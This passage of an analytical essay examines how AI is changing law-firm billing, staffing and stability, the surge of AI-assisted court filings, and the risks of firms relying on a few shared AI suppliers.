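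The partner loses nothing if she finds other clients for the freed hours. Otherwise, she could dismiss one associate, since the other three can still do all the work. If an associate costs £350,000 a year in total, this would bring profit back to about £1.37 million. To restore the full £1.88 million through higher rates alone, she would have to raise them by 27%. She could also charge the old price for each piece of work instead of billing by the hour, which would restore the full profit for as long as clients agreed to pay it.

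Many clients would welcome a different way of paying for legal work. Legal Reader's *AI Is Transforming Legal Work and Changing How Firms Charge for It* describes a KPMG survey in which 87% of general counsel preferred value-based pricing, where the fee depends on what the work is worth to the client, and 82% expected firms to explain how AI affects their fees. But a client who prefers a fixed fee may want predictability rather than a lower price. According to Mondaq (2026), 71% of clients prefer flat fees, yet 83% of firms say clients are not yet pushing for cost cuts linked to AI.

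Legal Cheek's *AI will destroy the billable hour, says Anthropic's top lawyer* (2026) reports that Jeff Bleich, Anthropic's general counsel, told a San Diego conference that AI would eliminate the "tedious" work that has made some lawyers wealthy. He promised not to "starve" outside firms, but said those that adapted fastest would overtake the rest. Bleich has two reasons to criticise hourly billing, since he buys legal services and his employer sells the technology he expects to replace part of them.

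Clients can also reduce what they buy. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI shakes up big law, threatening the billable hour*, Nick West of the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that some clients might ask for 90% quality because they don't care about perfection. Some firms now let clients choose between cheaper work done mostly by AI and more expensive work led by lawyers. Other firms get requests just to check what a client's own AI has produced. If the furniture company drafted its own notice and paid for one hour of review, its law firm would lose most of the fee but still be responsible for its advice on the notice. Whether cheaper options lower a firm's income depends on how many of the clients who choose them would otherwise have paid full price rather than bought nothing.

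### Baker McKenzie

In November 2026 Baker McKenzie, one of the ten largest law firms in the world, said it was encouraging its lawyers to price by value instead of by the hour. Its chair, Sunny Mann, said the hourly rate "isn't the right metric" and expected other firms to follow, according to Legal Cheek. The firm will still bill by the hour where value pricing doesn't suit the work. Analysts told Law360 Pulse that the announcement was unlikely to make firms across the industry quickly follow.

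Value pricing may be a way for Baker McKenzie to protect its income, since a firm that agrees a price in advance keeps whatever money AI saves. This protection would weaken if rivals, including firms built around AI, offered the same work for less. The change in pricing doesn't show that the firm's income is falling.

Baker McKenzie had already cut its costs. Landymore's *Law Firm Sacks Hundreds of Employees Amid Pivot to AI* reports that in February 2026 the firm planned to dismiss between 600 and 1,000 support staff in research, marketing, secretarial work and other functions. ECO's *Firma de advogados Baker McKenzie está a deixar de cobrar clientes* (2026) counts more than 12,700 people at the firm, of whom about 6,200 are lawyers or other legal professionals. On those figures, the cuts would affect roughly one in ten to one in seven of the staff who are not legal professionals.

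It is hard to tell how many of those jobs AI took over. A Baker McKenzie spokesperson said the firm had reviewed how it works, "including through our use of AI", but also mentioned efficiency and investment in other roles. Companies cited AI in announcing more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025, and critics call some of this "AI washing", meaning that managers blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Management professor Peter Cappelli points out that many employers are dismissing people in anticipation of AI that has not yet taken over the work. To judge Baker McKenzie's case, one would need to know whether AI, colleagues or nobody now does the research that the dismissed staff did.

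The cuts are also small relative to the firm's revenue. If each job cost $80,000 a year, cutting 1,000 of them would save $80 million, about 2% of its $3.64 billion revenue in the 2025 financial year. That is far less than the firm would lose from a 21% fall in revenue like the one in the example.

Shortly before the news about Baker McKenzie, Anthropic released a plugin that automates some legal tasks, and share prices fell sharply. Landymore attributes the sell-off to fears of layoffs and to the worry that the plugin would make expensive professional software obsolete. The fall reflects what investors expected over a few days in February, but it is poor evidence of actual losses at law firms or their suppliers, which had hardly had time to lose any business to the plugin.

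### Rates, hours and revenue in 2026

Large American firms had a very good year, which is the best evidence against a sudden collapse in fees. Mondaq reports that their billing rates rose by 7.1% and their revenue by a double-digit percentage, and quotes Bloomberg's observation that billable hours were "surging even as firms adopt AI". The article argues for flat fees, so its author had no reason to make hourly billing look good.

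This may be partly because lawyers use the freed time to do more work. Legal Cheek mentions a report in which 56% of lawyers said they were spending the time AI saved on additional billable work. Cheaper legal work may also lead clients to ask for more of it, such as reviews of contracts they used to sign unread. Employment has held up too. NALP found that the class of 2025 still had strong job prospects despite cuts in government hiring. A legal recruiter had never been busier than in the week after Weil, Gotshal & Manges announced its closure.

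Low use is another, less reassuring explanation. Research cited by Mondaq found that only about 30% of people with access to a firm's AI tools use them on a typical day, and that 67% of firms report only a marginal effect. If firms have barely started to use AI, a good year is weak evidence of what will happen when most of their lawyers use it daily. The tools are also improving quickly, with agents completing a growing share of long legal tasks.

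Raising rates would not make up for the partner's losses in the example either. If she charged 7.1% more for the remaining hours, she would recover about £228,000, roughly a quarter of her lost profit. The 2026 figures are reassuring because firms are selling more hours, and would stop being reassuring if hours fell while higher rates kept revenue up.

### How departures feed on one another

High revenue protects a law firm less than it would a manufacturer, because partners can leave and their clients can follow them. Firms also keep little in reserve. Under the traditional model, according to Semafor, the money goes to the partners at the end of each year.

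Weil, a New York firm with about 1,200 lawyers, had revenue of more than $2 billion in 2025 and profit of almost $5.6 million per partner, according to Reuters' *Selon certaines sources, Weil Gotshal a voté en faveur de sa dissolution*. ECO's *Sócios aprovam encerramento da Weil Gotshal* (2026) adds that the firm had no debt. In September 2026, Michael Aiello, who led its corporate practice, announced that he was moving to a rival, and others followed. In October, merger talks with Willkie Farr & Gallagher failed. Ramona Nee, whom the firm had chosen as its next leader, declined the job and joined a group of 40 lawyers moving to Kirkland & Ellis.

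On 28 October the management committee recommended winding down the firm. *Weil Partners Vote To Dissolve Firm* (Moritz-Rabson, 2026) reports that the partners voted to dissolve it on 10 November. According to ECO, 97% of the vote was in favour. These accounts attribute the dissolution to the defections, the failed merger and the succession, not to AI.

An example shows how such a profitable firm can fail so quickly. Suppose ten partners each bring in £3 million and the firm has fixed costs of £15 million, so each partner earns £1.5 million. Rival firms have offered four of them £1.4 million, £1.2 million, £1 million and £800,000, so nobody wants to move. Then one of the other partners retires and her clients leave.

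| Partners | Revenue | Profit | Profit per partner | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £30m | £15m | £1.5m | The partner who retires |
| 9 | £27m | £12m | £1.33m | The partner offered £1.4m |
| 8 | £24m | £9m | £1.13m | The partner offered £1.2m |
| 7 | £21m | £6m | £0.86m | The partner offered £1m |
| 6 | £18m | £3m | £0.5m | The partner offered £800,000 |
| 5 | £15m | None | None | |

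In a real firm, profit would fall more slowly, because the firm would cut some costs and partners who leave often take associates with them. But partners can also anticipate these departures. The partner with an offer of £800,000 may accept it as soon as the first colleague leaves, because the offer might not last.

AI could start the same sequence of departures. If it reduced the firm's revenue by 5% before anyone left, each partner would earn £1.35 million, and the one with an offer of £1.4 million would have a reason to leave. Every later departure in the table would then follow. No firm is known to have failed this way. An opinion column in Semafor predicts that AI will divide firms into those that can afford large investments, such as Kirkland with its $500 million plan, and those that must merge to keep up. If it is right, more firms will depend on merger talks like the ones that failed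 at Weil.

### What happens to clients and staff

Weil's clients did not lose their lawyers immediately. Reuters journalists Scarcella and Merken (2026) explain that lawyers have a professional duty to keep serving clients while they move to other firms. Weil appointed a three-member committee to collect unpaid fees, meet the firm's obligations and oversee the transfer of client matters (Weil, 2026). ECO expects the partners' roles to end on 1 January 2027, about two months after the recommendation.

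Two months is enough for a well-known company with an in-house legal team, but a smaller client could easily miss something. Suppose the furniture company has given its supplier 30 days' notice to fix the late deliveries, and its law firm announces on day 20 that it is closing. Somebody still has to record whether the supplier complied by day 30. The partner may take the file with her while the associate who read the delivery notes goes elsewhere. If an AI agent built the chronology on the old firm's platform, the new firm may receive the chronology without the searches and settings behind it, and so be unable to find out easily which mailboxes the agent skipped.

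Much of the harm falls on junior staff. Weil promised its associates and staff 90 days' pay and their year-end bonuses. Hindustan Times' *These Associates Had a Golden Ticket to Big Law* (2026) reports that the firm had about 600 associates and withdrew its job offers for the summer of 2027 the day after announcing the closure. Its newest associates had started nine days before the announcement. One recruiter arranged more than 100 interviews for Weil lawyers within days, so many of them will probably find work. But when Dewey & LeBoeuf, another large firm, collapsed in 2012, 80% of its partners stayed at large firms and only about half of its associates did. One firm's failure can therefore deprive the whole profession of some of its future supervisors.

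### Cheap claims and expensive reading

Unlike a law firm, a court generally has to deal with any claim that meets its formal requirements. In *AI and Civil Justice*, a lecture given in May 2026, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Briggs warned of a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from litigants in person. The work of drafting a claim used to discourage many people from suing, including some with good claims. Someone with a grievance can now describe it to a chatbot and receive a passable claim within seconds, paying only the court fee. Court staff and judges take far longer to read the claim, and longer still to decide it.

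Courts can absorb extra cases until they reach capacity, and then delays build up quickly. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 950. If claims rise by 10%, it receives 1,045 a month and has a backlog of 540 cases after a year. If each case also takes 10% longer because the parties file more documents, the court can decide only about 909 a month. The backlog then grows by about 136 cases a month and reaches about 1,600 after a year, which is nearly two months' work.

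In American federal courts, people without lawyers are bringing more civil cases and a larger share of the total. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases and found that this share was roughly 11% for about two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that the number of these cases rose from 27,370 in 2023 to 41,490 in 2025.

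The total number of cases has risen much less than the number brought by people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared the average quarter before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cases brought by people without lawyers rose by 55%, but cases brought by lawyers fell by 3%, so the total rose by only 2.9%. More of the added burden seems to come from activity within each case than from the number of cases. Shah and Levy found that, by mid-2025, the number of documents and other entries that cases brought by people without lawyers generated in their first 180 days was 158% above its earlier average in each court.

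Thubron describes an extreme case in *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*. A Minnesota man sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a judge with a handwritten complaint, and the court dismissed it within a month. Three months later, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, he submitted a neatly typed complaint and 50 further filings. The court dismissed the case again, but only after staff had read and recorded every filing.

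### How much of the rise is due to AI

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They say their evidence is descriptive and doesn't prove that AI caused the rise in cases.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise in people going to court without lawyers began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that falling behind on debts has long driven people to do so. Their share of cases also grew after the 2008 financial crisis, from 10% to 14% by 2012. In 2025, federal agencies dropped many cases they might have brought on people's behalf. The response also calls AI detectors unreliable.

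The objection about detectors is the weakest. The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints filed before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain a rise to 18%. If it misses AI text that people have reworded, the true share is higher. The timing is harder to judge. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of cases without lawyers was almost flat before ChatGPT and rose by about three percentage points a year afterwards, even after accounting for the pandemic and the mix of cases. The analysis did not account for household debt or the change of government.

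The causes can work together. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes how cases brought by people without lawyers in the federal court in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100. Nearly all of the growth came from people asking the court to make the immigration agency decide their delayed applications. The delays gave them a reason to sue, and AI lowered the cost of doing so. An online guide told them to draft the claim with Microsoft's free chatbot and file it in Vermont, because the court there was fast.

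People have filed more claims, but they have not been more successful. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. People with weak claims may be more likely to use AI, or AI may encourage people to file weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped.

Judges' experiences with AI-assisted filings differ. Law360 Pulse's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports that cases from people without lawyers in New Jersey's federal court rose by more than 80% between 2024 and the first 11 months of 2026. A Washington State judge says that people who used to file one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes. But James Boasberg, the chief federal judge in Washington, D.C., has not noticed a significant increase on his docket and finds such filings somewhat more coherent than before.

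Shah has warned that courts may "grind to a halt", according to Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*. That remains a prediction, since the average length of cases had not measurably risen. Law firms also get some of the extra work, and lawyers told Futurism that having to deal with many AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. A surge in claims could therefore support the firms' revenue for a while, at their clients' expense.

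### Claims and complaints in England

The English figures show a record number of claims but little sign yet of the flood that Briggs expects. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 new claims between April and June 2026, up 11% in a year. The Ministry of Justice thinks the likely cause is private parking companies pursuing drivers for unpaid charges. Courts gave 94% of judgments by default, without a contest. The median wait for a small claims trial rose by less than a week, to 41 weeks, and the wait for larger claims fell by six weeks.

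Employment tribunals, where many people represent themselves, look more worrying. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows that claims by individual workers rose by 28% in a year, while tribunals completed 6% fewer and open cases grew by 51%. The ministry's summary doesn't mention AI as a cause, and the fall in completed cases would have lengthened the queue even if claims had not risen. Still, the figures show how fast a backlog can grow once a tribunal receives more claims than it can decide.

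Complaining about a lawyer is free. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) recorded 8,955 reports of possible misconduct in the six months to April 2026, 58% more than two years earlier (*New data reveals significant rise in reports and investigations*, 2026). It doesn't name AI as the cause of the increase. The SRA has moved staff from other work to deal with the reports and says it cannot keep doing so.

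The share of complaints that the SRA investigates fell only from about 17% to 15%. A wave of worthless AI-generated complaints would have lowered it sharply, so many of the new reports seem to raise real concerns, although several can relate to the same firm. A law firm writing on Mondaq says complaints are longer as well as more numerous, and thinks AI is almost certainly part of the explanation. Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026) cites more direct evidence from the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about poor service. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found signs of AI in 51% of a sample of complaint files, and more than half of the complainants it surveyed said they had used AI.

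Courts have few easy ways to reduce the burden. Briggs rules out higher fees, which would keep out people with good claims and little money. A decade ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year that could have paid for more judges, but it disappeared during the pandemic and has not returned. He concludes that the courts will need AI to keep up, and that the public should choose which cases AI may decide. He also warns against waiting. In 2016 he proposed a committee to write rules for online courts, and ten years later it had not issued any.

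Page limits might help sooner. The judge in Washington state said she would prefer two or three pages explaining who the person is, what they want and why. A chatbot can write a hundred pages as easily as three, but a limit would still cap how much the judge has to read in each filing. The court would also have to limit the number of motions, and let people ask for more space when a case needs it.

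### When many firms depend on one supplier

A few companies supply much of the profession's AI. The Los Angeles Times calls Harvey and Legora the two giants of legal AI. Products with different names can also run on the same developer's model. Briggs points out that a very small number of mainly American corporations own the underlying platforms, and that the United Kingdom does not regulate them.

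An AI outage would do the most harm at firms that have reduced their staff. Suppose AI lets a firm complete 100 units of work a day, clients send it 95, and without AI the same staff could complete 70. If the model is unavailable for five working days, the firm falls 125 units behind. Once service returns, the firm has only five units of spare capacity a day, so it needs another 25 working days to catch up. Normally it could send urgent work to a competitor, but a competitor that uses the same model will have a backlog too.

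The clearest precedent for a sudden disruption to legal practice is the cyber-attack in November 2023 on CTS, a company that ran computer systems for many English law firms. The attack, which did not involve AI, cut firms off from their case files and delayed house purchases. A failure at a major AI developer could affect more firms, though most could still open their files and continue working at a slower pace.

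An unnoticed fault, such as an update that makes a shared model worse at reading contracts, could do more harm than an outage, because firms get no error message and keep relying on the model. Someone is more likely to notice the fault when many firms use the model. If each of 100 firms independently has a 5% chance of noticing it in a given week, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. But the others benefit only if a firm that notices tells somebody, and it may prefer to keep quiet about mistakes in its own clients' work. In June 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) began consulting on stronger rules about what firms must report, according to a notice accompanying its *SRA consults on additional rules on how firms handle complaints* (2026). The proposals aim to protect client money and identify risks earlier. A duty to report serious faults in AI tools would fit the second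 aim.

A customer can also lose a supplier over a political or commercial disagreement, even if the model still works well. Legal Cheek reports that the US Department of Defense effectively blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026 after contract negotiations collapsed. That dispute concerned one government customer, and there is no sign that it stopped law firms from using Claude.

Price rises could cause the same problem more slowly. The partner who dismissed an associate saved £350,000 a year. Her AI supplier could raise its charges by nearly that much before rehiring became cheaper, and by more if good associates had become hard to find.

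### What would soften a shock

The most useful protection against sudden disruption is being able to work without AI. A firm should keep its client files and a list of deadlines somewhere it can reach when the AI platform is down. It could also practise working without AI for half a day each quarter, which would take up less than 1% of the working year and show which tasks nobody can do by hand any more. If associates cannot build a chronology from a set of delivery notes in that time, for example, the firm will find out before a court deadline depends on it.

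A second supplier helps only if its product runs on a different model, so the firm should ask both suppliers which models they use. It should also try the second product on real files from time to time, so that staff know how to use it in an emergency.

Staged adoption limits the damage from a wrong guess about AI. A firm that moves one type of work at a time can compare the results with its old process and go back if they disappoint. Going back is harder once the firm has dismissed the people who ran that process. The partner in the first example might therefore wait a year before dismissing an associate, accepting £350,000 less profit to keep someone who could cover an outage or take on new work.

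Reserves would also give her more time. If she had kept 10% of her £1.88 million profit for each of the previous five years, she would have £940,000, enough to cover the first year's fall of £864,000. Partners who plan to retire soon have little reason to agree to this, because they would give up income for the benefit of those who stay. But a reserve could also stop the first few departures from reducing everyone else's pay, the effect that drives the sequence in the table of partners.

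When an English law firm fails, the Solicitors Regulation Authority can intervene by taking control of its files and client money and appointing another firm to handle urgent matters. It did this at Axiom Ince, which closed in October 2023. Mondaq's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) reports that, as a result, the Legal Services Board approved new rules in July 2026 that separate responsibility for a firm's legal compliance from responsibility for its finances. Small firms object to the cost. The rules should make it harder to misuse client money, but they would do little about a failed AI system or a rush of departing partners.

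Intervention works best when firms fail one at a time. Legal Cheek's *Misconduct reports against solicitors soar nearly 60% in two years* (2026) notes that a run of collapses has already put pressure on the SRA's compensation fund, and that the regulator has proposed a significant increase in solicitors' practising fees. If a shared fault or a fall in prices caused 50 firms to fail in a month, the SRA would need many other firms to take on their files, and those firms might be facing the same problem.

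An automated firm's cases could be harder for another solicitor to take over than a traditional firm's, where the solicitor can read the letters to see what comes next. If an automated firm has 2,000 unfinished debt claims, the next step in each may exist only as a setting in its software. The SRA could require such firms to export a plain list of their clients every night, with the stage and next deadline of each case, in a format that opens without the firm's own system.
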